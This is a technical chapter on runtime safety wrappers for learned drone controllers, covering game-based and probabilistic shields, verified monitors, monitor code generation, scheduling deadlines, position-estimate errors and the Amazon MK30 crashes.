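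Every winning state has at least one allowed action, because otherwise step 5 would have marked it as lost. A drone that starts in a winning state and takes only allowed actions therefore never breaks the rule, by the same argument as for the other wrappers. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if the environment in the model could then force a violation.

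The backward search resembles the reachability calculation described earlier, but it computes a yes or no for each state instead of a distance. Koenighofer and colleagues note that its running time grows only in proportion to the number of states and transitions.

### A drone on a line of cells

In a small example, a drone flies towards a boundary along a line of cells. Its speed is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. In each step it changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves at the new speed. The rule is that its distance to the boundary must stay at least 1 cell.

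Suppose the drone is at distance 3 with speed 1. If it accelerates to speed 2, it moves to distance 1, which is still legal. But in the next step it can slow only to speed 1, which takes it to distance 0. A violation is therefore unavoidable from distance 1 at speed 2, even though that state breaks no rule, so the shield blocks the acceleration. If the drone holds speed 1 instead, it moves to distance 2 and can still stop in time, so the shield allows that action.

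The first backward pass marks "distance 1, speed 2" as lost. The second pass finds no further states, because a drone at distance 2 with speed 2 can still brake to distance 1 and then stop. The finished table is:

| Distance | At speed 0 | At speed 1 | At speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hold | brake | lost |
| 2 or 3 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 4 or more | hold, accelerate | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold |

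So far the environment has been deterministic. Now suppose a gust can push a moving drone one extra cell in any step. A drone at distance 2 with speed 2 is then also lost, because even if it brakes to speed 1, it may move two cells. The shield now blocks a drone at speed 1 from accelerating at any distance below 6, compared with 4 in still air.

If gusts could also push a hovering drone, every state would be lost, because they could push it one cell per step until it crossed the boundary. Koenighofer and colleagues say that when no safe action exists, the practical solution is to lower the requirements. Here the engineer could also improve the model, for example by letting the drone fly backwards or by limiting how many gusts can occur in a row.

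The corridor rule fits the same example if the boundary is the corridor's entrance. Each combination of distance and speed now appears twice, once with the automaton in "waiting" and once in "cleared". Before clearance, the table above applies. The shield blocks the acceleration at distance 3 even though clearance might arrive in the next step, because its arrival is not guaranteed. After clearance, every action is allowed.

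Timing rules can also make the shield act earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield for a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again.

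### Fitting a real drone into the table

To apply the table to the running example, let a step last 1.5 seconds and a cell measure 11.25 m. Speed 2 is then 15 m/s, and slowing by one speed level per step means braking at 5 m/s². But the model dangerously underestimates the stopping distance. It predicts that a drone at speed 2 stops after one cell, or 11.25 m, whereas the real drone needs 22.5 m. This is because the model changes the speed instantly at the beginning of each step, while the real drone slows down gradually.

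Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require a conservative model that includes everything the real vehicle might do. A simple correction is to move the drone by the greater of its old and new speeds. Stopping from speed 2 then takes three cells, or 33.75 m. At speed 1, the shield now blocks acceleration below distance 6, even without wind. The model is now too cautious, but smaller cells and shorter steps would make it less so.

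Smaller cells mean more states. With half-metre cells covering 100 m along each axis and speeds in steps of 0.5 m/s up to 15 m/s in either direction, a drone moving along a line has 12,200 states. A drone moving in two dimensions has about 149 million, and one moving in three has about 1.8 trillion. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, the best current methods can handle billions of states. The program can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule, such as the destination, but it must keep the drone's position and velocity. For a plain no-fly zone, the stopping condition or a barrier function is usually simpler. A shield is more useful when the rule depends on past events, or when other moving objects make the problem a real game.

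The shield also needs a small program that converts the drone's state estimate into a state of the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that computes shields and connects them to standard training software, but the user still has to write this program. The program is as critical to safety as the table. If it rounds a distance of 3.9 cells up to 4 instead of down to 3, the shield allows an acceleration that it would otherwise have blocked.

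If the drone moves in a way that the model rules out, Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts the game as won and allows every action from then on. The drone then has no protection, so the designer should add a check that detects such a move and switches to a fallback controller.

### Filtering before or after the network chooses

The shield can act before or after the network chooses an action. In the cell example, at distance 3 and speed 1, a shield placed before the network limits its choices to "brake" and "hold". If the network chooses "accelerate", a shield placed after it replaces that choice with one of the allowed actions.

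Filtering the actions beforehand leaves the final choice to the network, which may have learned that braking now suits its route better than holding. This requires a training method that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Koenighofer and colleagues note that several common methods have versions that do, but adapting the others can be difficult.

Filtering afterwards works with any network, including one already trained without the shield, but the shield has to pick the replacement action. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the network rank several actions so that the shield can take the first safe one. In one of their simulations, a robot in a 15-by-9 grid found the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections.

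Filtering afterwards also lets a wrapper catch a disallowed action that the network chooses because of a software fault. Filtering beforehand can miss such an action, so a designer who uses it should still compare the final command with the table of allowed actions.

### Shields that accept a small risk

Treating the wind as an opponent rules out any action that an unlikely series of gusts could turn into a violation. A probabilistic shield uses probabilities instead. For each state and action it computes

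risk(state, action) = sum over next states of (probability of that state × lowest achievable risk from there)

An action's lowest achievable risk is the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps if the drone takes that action and then flies as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if this risk doesn't exceed a threshold. Koenighofer and colleagues explain that the number of steps has to be limited because even a very rare event is almost certain to happen over an unlimited time.

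Suppose in the cell example a gust pushes a moving drone one cell further with a probability of 5%. At speed 1, accelerating at distance 4 carries a 9.75% risk of a violation. At distance 5, a violation requires two gusts in a row, so the risk is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. At distance 6 it is zero. With a threshold of 1%, the shield allows acceleration at distance 5 or more, which is one cell closer than the shield that treats the wind as an opponent allows.

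If the first gust comes, the drone is at distance 2 with speed 2. Even braking then carries a 5% risk, so no action meets the threshold. In that case, Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows only the least risky action, which here is braking.

Koenighofer and colleagues tested such shields on a simulated delivery drone in a grid of buildings, where wind displaced it with a probability of 5%. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings. Shields with risk thresholds of 3% and 5% over 20 steps also allowed it to fly between the buildings, but slightly further from the walls. With a threshold of zero, it had to fly around the buildings. The drone learned faster and scored higher with the 3% and 5% shields than with no shield or the zero-risk shield.

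### What the threshold promises

More than 1% of flights can break the rule even when the threshold is 1%. The shield calculates the risk of each action as if the drone will fly as safely as possible afterwards, and it doesn't count risks the drone has already taken. If a network accelerates at distance 5 on 100 separate approaches, each one carries a risk of only 0.25%, but the probability of at least one violation is 22%.

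*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield of the usual kind can fully solve this problem. Suppose a drone's route leads to place A or place B with equal probability. At each place the network can choose a safe action or a reckless one that always breaks the rule, and the total probability of a violation may not exceed 50%. A network that is reckless at only one of the two places stays within the limit, but one that is reckless at both always breaks the rule. If the network chooses the reckless action at A, the shield can't determine what it would have done at B. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes unnecessarily with a network that is reckless only at A. If it allows the action, it has to block the reckless action at B to stay within the limit, which interferes unnecessarily with a network that is reckless only at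 B. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, the same problem arises in some models. It disappears at a limit of zero, where the ordinary shield is both safe and minimally restrictive.

Heck and colleagues therefore propose shields that give up part of one goal. An optimistic shield assumes that the network would have acted as safely as possible in all situations the drone didn't encounter. It adds up the extra risk taken on the current flight and allows only the safest actions once the total reaches the limit. It never blocks an acceptable network, but it doesn't guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. In the reckless example, it would allow both actions. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about all other situations. It guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in tests it allowed the same actions as a zero-risk shield.

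They also describe a shield that grows from records of earlier flights. It starts with only the safest actions and adds a recorded choice if the worst total risk stays within the limit. This shield keeps its guarantee and, in their tests, allowed significantly more actions than the pessimistic shield. It may add choices only between flights. Heck and colleagues prove that updating it during a flight can push the total risk over the limit, even though each version of the shield is safe by itself.

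*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) keeps the total within the limit by giving the network a risk budget. Before each action, the network must output the budget it would have in each possible next state, and the expected value of these budgets must not exceed its current budget. In the example of A and B, the network would have to assign its whole budget to one of the two places in advance. This is why the shield can guarantee the limit and still allow almost every acceptable behaviour without contradicting Heck and colleagues' proof. A network that outputs only flight commands can't use the shield unchanged, because something has to divide the budget.

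### When the probabilities come from data

Engineers rarely know the exact probability of a gust. They can estimate it by counting gusts, but a small sample can mislead. If the true probability is 5% per move, there is a 36% chance of seeing no gusts in 20 moves. A shield that uses this count directly sets the probability to zero and allows the acceleration at distance 4 as risk-free, when its real risk is 9.75%.

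A robust shield uses a range of probabilities instead and assumes the worst value in it. After 20 moves without a gust, a standard 95% interval runs from 0 to 16.8%. Accelerating at distance 5 could then carry a risk of 0.168², or 2.8%, so the shield blocks it. After 2,000 moves with 100 gusts, the upper end is about 6% and the risk is at most about 0.4%, so the shield allows the acceleration.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated tasks, including a version of the game Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields built on single estimates often missed the required safety level with small or moderate numbers of samples, although their networks often scored well on the task. Shields built on ranges met the required level whenever the program could construct them. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield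 existed, and with slightly more, the networks scored poorly. The researchers judged safety from only 15 runs per test, so the guarantee rests mainly on their proof. It holds with 95% confidence because the samples could still be misleading.

The shield must also look far enough ahead. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a simulation where the first decision commits the vehicle for 100 steps to either a safe road or a risky, higher-reward one. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield allowed the risky road and 40.1% of the final runs were unsafe, as many as without a shield, while with a lookahead of 100 steps no runs were unsafe. A drone's shield should therefore look ahead at least as far as the longest commitment the network can make, such as flying into a corridor too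 narrow for the drone to turn around.

### Training with the shield on

A shield can also protect the drone while the network is still learning and trying out many bad actions. In another test by Koenighofer and colleagues, a simulated delivery drone had to avoid a second drone, which the shield's model treated as trying to hit it. The shielded drone never collided during training and learned the task in a fraction of the time taken by an unshielded drone, which collided many times before it performed about as well. Alshiekh and colleagues found the same pattern with a neural network that drove a simulated car around a block. Without a shield, the car was still hitting walls at the end of training.

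A shield is less reliable when it has to learn the probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues update the shield every 1,000 training runs with the data collected so far. In 5% of the steps, the learning algorithm picks a random action and may ignore the shield, so violations can still occur during training. Without this exception, a cautious shield could prevent the vehicle from ever collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. In a task that rewards flying close to a gravity well, 99.2% of the final runs without a shield were unsafe despite a strong penalty for crashing, compared with about 4% with one. The shield also lowered the average reward from about 30 to 8.

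Assuming the worst about unknown probabilities didn't always produce the safest network. In a task where one aircraft had to avoid another, a cautious shield kept the aircraft on the first tolerable route it found, because that route had the most data and so looked safest. Shields that assumed the best about unfamiliar actions let the aircraft explore and sometimes find a safer route.

The main danger of training with a shield is that the network comes to depend on it, as Phan and colleagues' pendulum networks and Findeisen and colleagues' maze-flying networks did. Suppose the network chooses "accelerate" at distance 3, the shield changes this to "hold", and the flight goes well. If the training algorithm credits the good result to "accelerate", the network learns that accelerating there is fine. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this, because the shield will always correct the action. Alternatively,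 they propose penalising the network for each corrected action, but warn that the trained network may still choose unsafe actions. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the result to the action the drone carried out, which at least avoids teaching the network something false.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a related test with a network that chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one. When the researchers removed the wrapper and its penalty, the best network for a simulated quadrotor waited an average of 0.222 seconds between commands instead of 0.281, and one measure of how far the quadrotor strayed tripled. They conclude that the wrapper shapes what the network learns and provides a minimum level of safety that the network can exploit. Because they removed the wrapper's override and the penalty together,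 the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

A designer can measure how much a trained network depends on the wrapper by testing it in simulation with the wrapper on and off, and comparing both results with those of a network trained without a wrapper. One training run of each kind isn't enough, because the outcome depends partly on chance. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) used ten random seeds for each combination it compared and trained 880 agents in all. For the example drone, the most important measure is how often the network enters the zone with the wrapper off. If that number is high, the network relies on the wrapper for ordinary flying, and any error in the table or in the position estimate is much more likely to end in a violation.

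## What is proved, and keeping the running code true to the proof

The wrappers in the previous sections all offer the same kind of guarantee. For the example drone, the theorem is that if

- the drone takes off in the safe set,
- the motion model covers everything the real drone can do,
- the errors in the state estimate stay within their assumed limits,
- the fallback keeps the drone in the safe set, and
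- every check and every handover happens on time,

then the drone never enters the no-fly zone.

The proof is the cycle-by-cycle induction given earlier, and each step uses some of these premises. The safe take-off covers the first check. After a passed check, the error limits and the motion model guarantee that the drone stays in the safe set until the wrapper can next act. After a failed check, the fallback and the deadlines guarantee the same.

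Any one of these premises can fail while the others hold. SOTER's 34 simulated crashes came from missed deadlines. The delivery robot that strayed more than 5 m from its path had a motion model without wheel slip. All the designs need a safe start, a sound motion model and a state estimate within its limits, but they differ in the other two premises:

| Design | What it needs from the fallback | What must happen on time |
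|---|---|---|
| Switching | A proof before flight that it never leaves the safe region | The check, then the fallback's first command |
| Stored plans | Nothing in advance, because the wrapper checks each plan in flight | The next command of the stored plan |
| Barrier filter | Nothing, if every safe state has a permitted command | The optimisation, in every cycle |
| Mixing | A path that stays within the limits and ends in a safe state | The simulation of that path, in every cycle |
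| Shield | Nothing, because every winning state has an allowed action | One decision per step of the finite model |

The theorem's conclusion covers only the stated rule. If the list of rules were empty, the conclusion would hold for every flight, including flights that crash.

### A version that a computer has checked

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, prove a general theorem of this kind for switching designs. They work at NASA's Langley Research Center and use PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof. An engineer who wants to apply the theorem has to prove three statements about a particular vehicle. For the example drone they are:

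- At take-off, the drone is outside the zone, and it either passes the monitor's check or can still stop in time.
- After a passed check, whatever the network does until the next one, the drone stays outside the zone. If the next check fails, the drone can still stop in time.
- From any state in which the drone can still stop in time, the fallback keeps it outside the zone for as long as it runs.

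Only the second statement involves the network, and the engineer needs to know just how fast the network can make the drone fly and accelerate. If the fallback may hand control back to the network, the engineer must also prove that it does so only in states that pass the check.

One example is a fixed-wing aircraft that has to stay inside a circular area. The network may fly it anywhere in an inner circle. In the ring around that circle, the fallback turns the aircraft left until it points at the centre and then flies it there. Suppose the aircraft can reach 15 m/s both north-south and east-west, which makes 21.2 m/s diagonally, and turns at 0.4 radians (23 degrees) per second. With checks 0.1 seconds apart, it can overshoot the inner circle by 2.1 m before the fallback starts. Its turning circle has a radius of up to 53 m. The ring needs room for the full diameter, because an aircraft flying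 along the edge with the outside on its left will first turn outwards. With the overshoot, the ring must be 108 m wide. The inner circle also needs a radius of more than 150 m. If it were smaller, the turning circle could enclose the centre, and the aircraft would circle without ever pointing at it.

Such conditions are easy to miss without a formal proof. In another example, one drone must keep its distance from a drone it is following. Slagel and colleagues discovered only while proving this that the time between checks must not exceed the time the follower takes to brake from its highest speed to its lowest. Their models leave out wind and sensor error, so an engineer would have to add both before using the numbers.

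### Checking the motion model in flight

No proof can establish that a real drone behaves like its model, but a program can check during the flight whether it has so far. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives this check from the model that the engineers have proved safe.

The model describes one control cycle and leaves some things open, such as what the network will do. For the example drone, it could allow any constant acceleration u between −5 and 5 m/s² until the next check, which comes at most 0.1 seconds later. The monitor remembers the previous distance d and speed v. After t seconds it reads new values, d′ and v′. The drone has followed the model if some permitted acceleration leads from the old values to the new ones:

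there is a u between −5 and 5 with v′ = v + u·t and d′ = d − v·t − ½·u·t²

Searching for u in flight would waste computing time, so a theorem prover eliminates it beforehand. The equation for the speed gives u = (v′ − v)/t. Substituting this into the equation for the distance leaves a test without unknowns:

t ≤ 0.1 and |v′ − v| ≤ 5t and d − d′ = t · (v + v′)/2

If the speed rises from 15 to 15.3 m/s in 0.1 seconds, the test passes provided the drone has come 1.515 m closer. A rise to 15.8 m/s fails because it would take an acceleration of 8 m/s². The cause may be a gust or a sensor error.

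Mitsch and Platzer's software automates these steps. It tries to prove that the model can get from arbitrary old values to arbitrary new ones. This can't succeed for all values, and the conditions left unproved become the test.

If the flight starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive readings passes the monitor's test, the current state provably obeys the rule. Each passed test means that the model could have made the same step. Together, the steps form a flight that the model could have made, and the engineers have already proved that all such flights are safe.

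Real readings almost never satisfy an exact equation, so a monitor derived from an idealised model would keep triggering the fallback. To avoid this, designers can add the expected sensor noise and disturbances to the model and prove the enlarged model safe. The monitor's test then has some tolerance, but the safety margin must be larger.

### Why the test can fail too late

When the test fails, the wrapper switches to the fallback, but the safety proof no longer applies. The test compares measurements, so it detects a deviation only after it has happened, and by then the drone may be too close to the no-fly zone to brake in time.

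Suppose a damaged rotor has reduced the example drone's braking from 5 to 3 m/s². The drone cruises at 15 m/s, which the model allows, and every test passes. The fallback takes over 38.3 m from the boundary. In this mode the model allows only full braking, so the speed should fall by 0.5 m/s between checks. It falls by only 0.3 m/s, so the test fails, but the fallback is already braking as hard as it can. With a 0.4-second delay, the drone needs 6 + 37.5 = 43.5 m to stop, so it ends up 5.2 m inside the zone. A short brake test after take-off, far from any zone, would have revealed the damage in time.

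Mitsch and Platzer address this with another monitor that looks ahead. Before each command goes to the motors, it checks whether any deviation from the model, up to a stated size, could make the next state unsafe. If so, it hands over control. The drone's stopping distance has to allow for the same deviations. If braking may be as weak as 3 m/s², the handover distance grows from 38.3 to 57.6 m. The method has to assume some limit on the deviations, because no wrapper can protect a vehicle that might do anything.

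### From the model to machine code

Even if the model is right, a programmer can make a mistake when turning the test into code. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) guards against such mistakes with a chain of proofs from the motion model to the instructions the processor executes.

Their software takes a proved model and generates a program that contains the ModelPlex tests and the fallback. The model uses exact real numbers, which a processor can't store, so the program replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, both 32-bit integers. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. If the drone's distance is between 38 and 39 m and the required distance is 38.3 m, the result is unknown, which the program treats as a failed check. A compiler that its developers have proved correct then translates the program into machine code.

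Bohrer and colleagues tried this on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s. In the model, the robot may drive only if it can't reach the obstacle before the next check. In one test, a deliberately faulty controller jumped to full speed near an obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm away, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 cm to spare. The model assumes that the robot stops instantly, which is nearly true at this speed but would be badly wrong for a drone at 15 m/s. The same software also handled a model with acceleration and a model of a train.

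The chain still depends on some unproved parts. The user supplies the code that reads the sensors and drives the motors. The unproved controller must not be able to overwrite the monitor's memory, and the program stops if it runs out of memory. If the motion test fails, the generated program leaves its control loop and returns to the user's own recovery code, which nobody has verified even though a drone in the air depends on it.

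### A geofence rule as a stream program

Most engineers start from a written rule rather than a proved motion model, and they need a small, reliable program that checks the rule. Several languages designed for this treat each input as a stream, which is a sequence with one value per time step. The engineer writes formulas over streams, and a compiler produces the monitor. NASA uses one of these languages, Copilot, for experimental drones and rovers.

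Here is the stopping condition for the example drone in this style, with a value every 0.1 seconds:

previous = 0 at first, then the distance one step earlier

speed = max(0, (previous − distance) / 0.1)

call "brake" whenever distance < 3.4 + 0.4 · speed + (speed + 2)² / 10

At 15 m/s the right-hand side of the last line is 38.3 m, as in the earlier calculation. The example computes speed from measured distances to show how a rule can use the past. A real monitor would take the speed from the state estimator, because a 30 cm jump in the measured distance changes the computed speed by 3 m/s.

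Copilot's compiler turns such formulas into a C program. Each stream that needs earlier values gets a fixed-length buffer, which here holds one number, the previous distance. The flight software calls one function, "step", every 0.1 seconds. This function computes the speed, compares the distances, calls "brake" if necessary and stores the new distance. The engineer writes the "brake" function separately. The generated program contains no loops or recursion, and its memory use never grows.

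RTLola, another language, from the German research centre CISPA, accepts inputs that arrive at different rates and can compute, say, an average over the last two seconds. R2U2, which began at NASA, checks rules written in temporal logic with time limits, such as "after a warning, the drone must be braking within 0.3 seconds", and can run on a programmable chip beside the flight computer.

### Proving that the generated code matches the rule

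A bug in the monitor's compiler can disable the wrapper without anyone noticing. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called CopilotVerifier that proves that each C program the compiler produces does what the Copilot formulas require, rather than proving the compiler itself correct.

This proof is also an induction. The tool shows that

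1. the buffers in the C program start with the same values as the streams,
2. if the two match at some step, they also match after the next one, and
3. at every step both versions call the same functions, such as "brake", with the same arguments.

It breaks these statements into small logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. For a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, it produces 5 formulas for the start and 44 for the step, 30 of which check that the program never reads or writes outside its buffer. The user normally only has to start the tool.

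During development, the tool exposed bugs in Copilot, and Scott and colleagues list eight reports from 2021 and 2022. In some cases the C program accessed memory outside its buffer. In others the compiler produced invalid C code or chose the wrong operation for a type of number. In one case the C program's sign function returned 1 for an input of 0, when it should have returned 0. A rule that used this function to tell whether a drone was approaching a zone would have treated a hovering drone as a moving one. Scott and colleagues think random testing would probably have missed some of the memory errors. The Copilot developers have fixed all these bugs.

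The tool has also checked monitors for real aircraft software. One decides whether a drone is too close to another aircraft, and its main formula took less than a second to prove. Others flew on drones at NASA Langley and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite signal. For those flights, the team used randomised tests, not proofs, to show that the monitors' running time and memory use stayed within limits.

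The proof leaves several gaps:

- It covers an intermediate form of the program, which the widely used compiler Clang produces with its optimisations off. Clang still has to translate this correctly into machine code, and the version that flies may use optimisations.
- By default, the tool treats arithmetic on decimal numbers as a black box. It shows that both versions perform the same operations in the same order, but it doesn't show that rounding errors are harmless.
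- For whole numbers that could grow too large to store, the user may have to state a limit on the input. The tool takes this limit as true.
- The "brake" function is outside the proof, and the tool assumes that it leaves the monitor's memory alone.

The proof also doesn't cover the timing of the calls. If the flight software calls "step" every 0.05 seconds, the geofence program computes half the true speed. At a true speed of 15 m/s, it would then wait until the drone was 15.4 m from the zone before acting.

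The equivalence proof also cannot catch an error in the rule itself, because the C program will contain the same error. Suppose the engineer forgets the "max(0, …)" in the formula for the speed. A drone flying away from the zone at 15 m/s then has a speed of −15, and squaring this term makes the monitor require 14.3 m of distance from a drone that is already leaving. CopilotVerifier proves less about the machine code than VeriPhy does, and nothing about motion, but it works with a language that engineers already use, and its developers finished it in just under a year.

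### A separate unit for the geofence

Commercial drones often have a geofence inside the autopilot, where it shares the autopilot's sensors, processor and operating system. If the autopilot crashes, the geofence fails too. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues describe NASA's alternative, a separate box called Safeguard that fits on almost any small or midsize drone.

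Safeguard has its own satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter. Where buildings block satellite signals, it can add a second positioning system that uses ground transmitters. Before the flight, the operator loads one area the drone must stay in and any number of no-fly zones inside it, each defined as a polygon with a floor and a ceiling.

The box sends a warning when the drone reaches the outer boundary, which marks the warning area, and the autopilot can still turn the drone around. It sends a termination signal, which can cut the power to the motors, when the drone reaches the inner boundary, which marks the termination area. The inner boundary's distance from the no-fly zone is the farthest the drone could travel after a power cut. The outer boundary's distance is that number multiplied by a factor above 1 that the operator chooses.

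If the power is cut while a drone is flying level at 15 m/s and a height of 120 m, it falls for 4.9 seconds and lands 74 m further on, ignoring air resistance. From 50 m up it lands 48 m further on. Both distances are longer than the 38.3 m needed for braking, and the crash destroys the drone. But cutting the power works even when the autopilot, the network and the fallback controller have all failed, because it needs only a relay and gravity. The relay sits between the battery and the motors, so no faulty command can bypass it. Dill and colleagues accept a simple power cut only where a crash is acceptable, such as over an empty field, and suggest adding a parachute near people.

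The geometry in Safeguard's software, which uses the edge-counting test described earlier, is partly proved. The team used a theorem prover to show that the function for a single edge is correct, as are many other functions. They did not prove the whole counting method, which would probably require the Jordan curve theorem, a famously difficult result about closed curves having an inside and an outside.

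These proofs assume exact numbers, but the code rounds them. The team therefore ran both the code and an exact version on the same 500 polygons, with 200 test points each. Wherever the two versions disagreed about whether a point was inside, the team checked that the point lay very close to an edge. A margin of a few centimetres around each zone would make such disagreements harmless, though testing 100,000 points can't rule out a rare error elsewhere.

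Dill and colleagues also flew Safeguard on several multicopters. At NASA Langley they flew an eight-rotor drone close to buildings to degrade the satellite signal, and varied the number and shape of the zones. In many flights the termination signal made the drone land instead of cutting its power, which spared the vehicles but left the power cut untested in those flights. They don't report how many stops succeeded or how far from the boundary the drones stopped, so the flights provide little evidence of how reliable Safeguard is.

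The extra hardware adds weight, cost and power consumption. Dill and colleagues note that a drone with good sensors could run the software inside its existing system, but that this gives up some of the independence.

### Meeting the deadline on a shared computer

A small drone may have room for only one computer, which the network and the monitor must share, so the network can delay the monitor. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, shows how to prevent this without extra hardware.

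Real-time operating systems often give the highest priority to the program that runs most frequently. By a 1973 theorem, every program then meets its deadlines if together they need no more than 69% of the processor's time. Suppose the drone's flight control needs 4 of every 20 milliseconds, the network 5 of every 20 and the boundary check 21 of every 100. These shares add up to 66%, so the check always finishes on time as long as each program stays within its share. But the network has priority over the check because it runs more often, so if a bug makes the network run without end, the check never starts.

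The remedy begins with a time budget. The operating system stops the network after 5 milliseconds and lets it continue only in its next period. The budget protects the other programs, but a program that overruns its own budget still delivers its result late, so if the boundary check gets stuck, the drone keeps flying without it.

De Niza and colleagues therefore reserve the last part of each budget for a tiny, verified program that sends a safe command. In the example, the check could get 20 milliseconds and this program 1 millisecond. If the check hasn't finished after 20 milliseconds, the operating system interrupts it and the program orders the drone to brake. The check may still finish later, but its result is then based on an old position. At 15 m/s, a position one period old is off by 1.5 m, so the designer has to decide whether to use or discard the late result.

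de Niza and colleagues tested this on a small indoor drone that a person steered with a game controller. Their geofence monitor called a general-purpose logic solver in every cycle, and they could never guarantee how long the solver would take. When it took too long, the reserved program made the drone hover, and the drone stayed inside its area. As they made the solver faster, these interruptions became rarer. A monitor without loops, such as Copilot's generated code, makes the problem much smaller, because an engineer can work out its longest running time before the flight.

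## When the monitor's inputs are wrong

A monitor checks an estimate of the drone's position, and the safety theorem assumes that the estimate's error stays within a stated limit, which is 3 m in the running example. Suppose the drone flies at a steady 15 m/s and the estimate places it 30 m farther from the no-fly zone than it is. The wrapper hands over at an estimated 38.3 m from the zone, when the true distance is 8.3 m. With 0.4 seconds of delay, the drone needs 28.5 m to stop, so it stops 20.2 m inside the zone, while its logged position is almost 10 m outside.

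### Where position errors come from

A satellite receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. Near tall buildings, some signals bounce off a wall before reaching the receiver, which lengthens their path and makes the calculated position wrong. Zongo and Wei (2026) state in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* that such reflections can cause errors of more than tens of metres in cities. Buildings can also block the signals completely.

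People can cause similar problems deliberately by drowning out the signals (jamming) or transmitting false ones (spoofing). A receiver that has lost its signals usually reports this, and the wrapper can then switch to a fallback that needs no satellite position, such as landing. Reflected and false signals are more dangerous because the receiver may keep delivering wrong positions that look normal.

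ModelPlex's motion test catches only some of these errors. It compares the distance the drone has covered between two readings with its speed, so it catches a sudden 30 m jump but misses a constant 30 m offset, which cancels out when the monitor subtracts one reading from the other.

Delay also makes an estimate wrong. If a position is 0.2 seconds old when it reaches the monitor, the network may have accelerated the drone towards the zone in the meantime. The total delay grows from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, which increases the distance required at 15 m/s from 38.3 to 45.3 m.

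### From an error bound to a margin

If designers know how large the errors can be, they apply the stopping condition to the worst state that fits the estimate. For position, they subtract the maximum error from the estimated distance to the no-fly zone, so each metre of possible error removes one metre of usable airspace. Errors in speed remove more. If the true speed may be 1 m/s higher than the estimated 15 m/s, the required distance rises by 3.9 m, to 42.2 m, mostly because the drone needs more distance to brake.

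If the bound is too small, the proof no longer applies, and the wrapper may not detect this. If it is too large, the drone loses airspace it could safely use. With a bound of 30 m instead of 3 m, a hovering drone has to stay 30.8 m from any zone, which leaves a strip 18 m wide down the middle of an 80 m corridor. A bound of 40 m closes the corridor. A monitor can adjust the bound to the accuracy the receiver reports, but reflections can make the receiver overstate its accuracy, so this bound can also be too small.

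### Two delivery drones that cut their motors in the air

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story based on documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that the first drone cut power to its six propellers 217 feet (66 m) above the ground. Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet (56 m). Each drone measured its height with lidar, a distance sensor that uses laser pulses. False readings caused the software to register that the drones had landed.

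According to DroneDJ (2025), the NTSB told the New York Post that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down". The investigators' record, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power.

Sources disagree about whether rain played a role. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain and that the update had made their lidars more prone to error in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. The final report is probably more reliable on the weather. Both accounts attribute the incident to false altitude readings during a test of new software.

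Switching off the motors after landing is a sensible rule, and the software followed it. A safety wrapper with the same rule and input would have switched them off too.

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, also had two metal prongs underneath that were pushed in on landing. One of Bloomberg's sources said the drone's software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading has no effect unless a prong also gives a false signal. If each sensor wrongly signalled a landing once in 1,000 flights, independently of the others, two or more would do so in about three flights per million. Amazon called it irresponsible to assume that the older system would have prevented the crashes, and said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors.

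That calculation depends on the sensors failing independently. Two drones with the same kind of lidar and the same new software failed in the same way within four minutes, so a vote among three such lidars might have produced a unanimous wrong answer. The prongs work on a different principle from lidar. Amazon says it now combines several sensor inputs so that a wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident, and the FAA approved changes to the altitude sensing in March 2025.

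### Correcting the network's input instead of its commands

A wrapper can check the network's command against a worst-case estimate, or it can give the network that estimate as input and let the network compute a command from it. Zongo and Wei compared these methods in a simulation with about 65 drones on crossing and merging routes.

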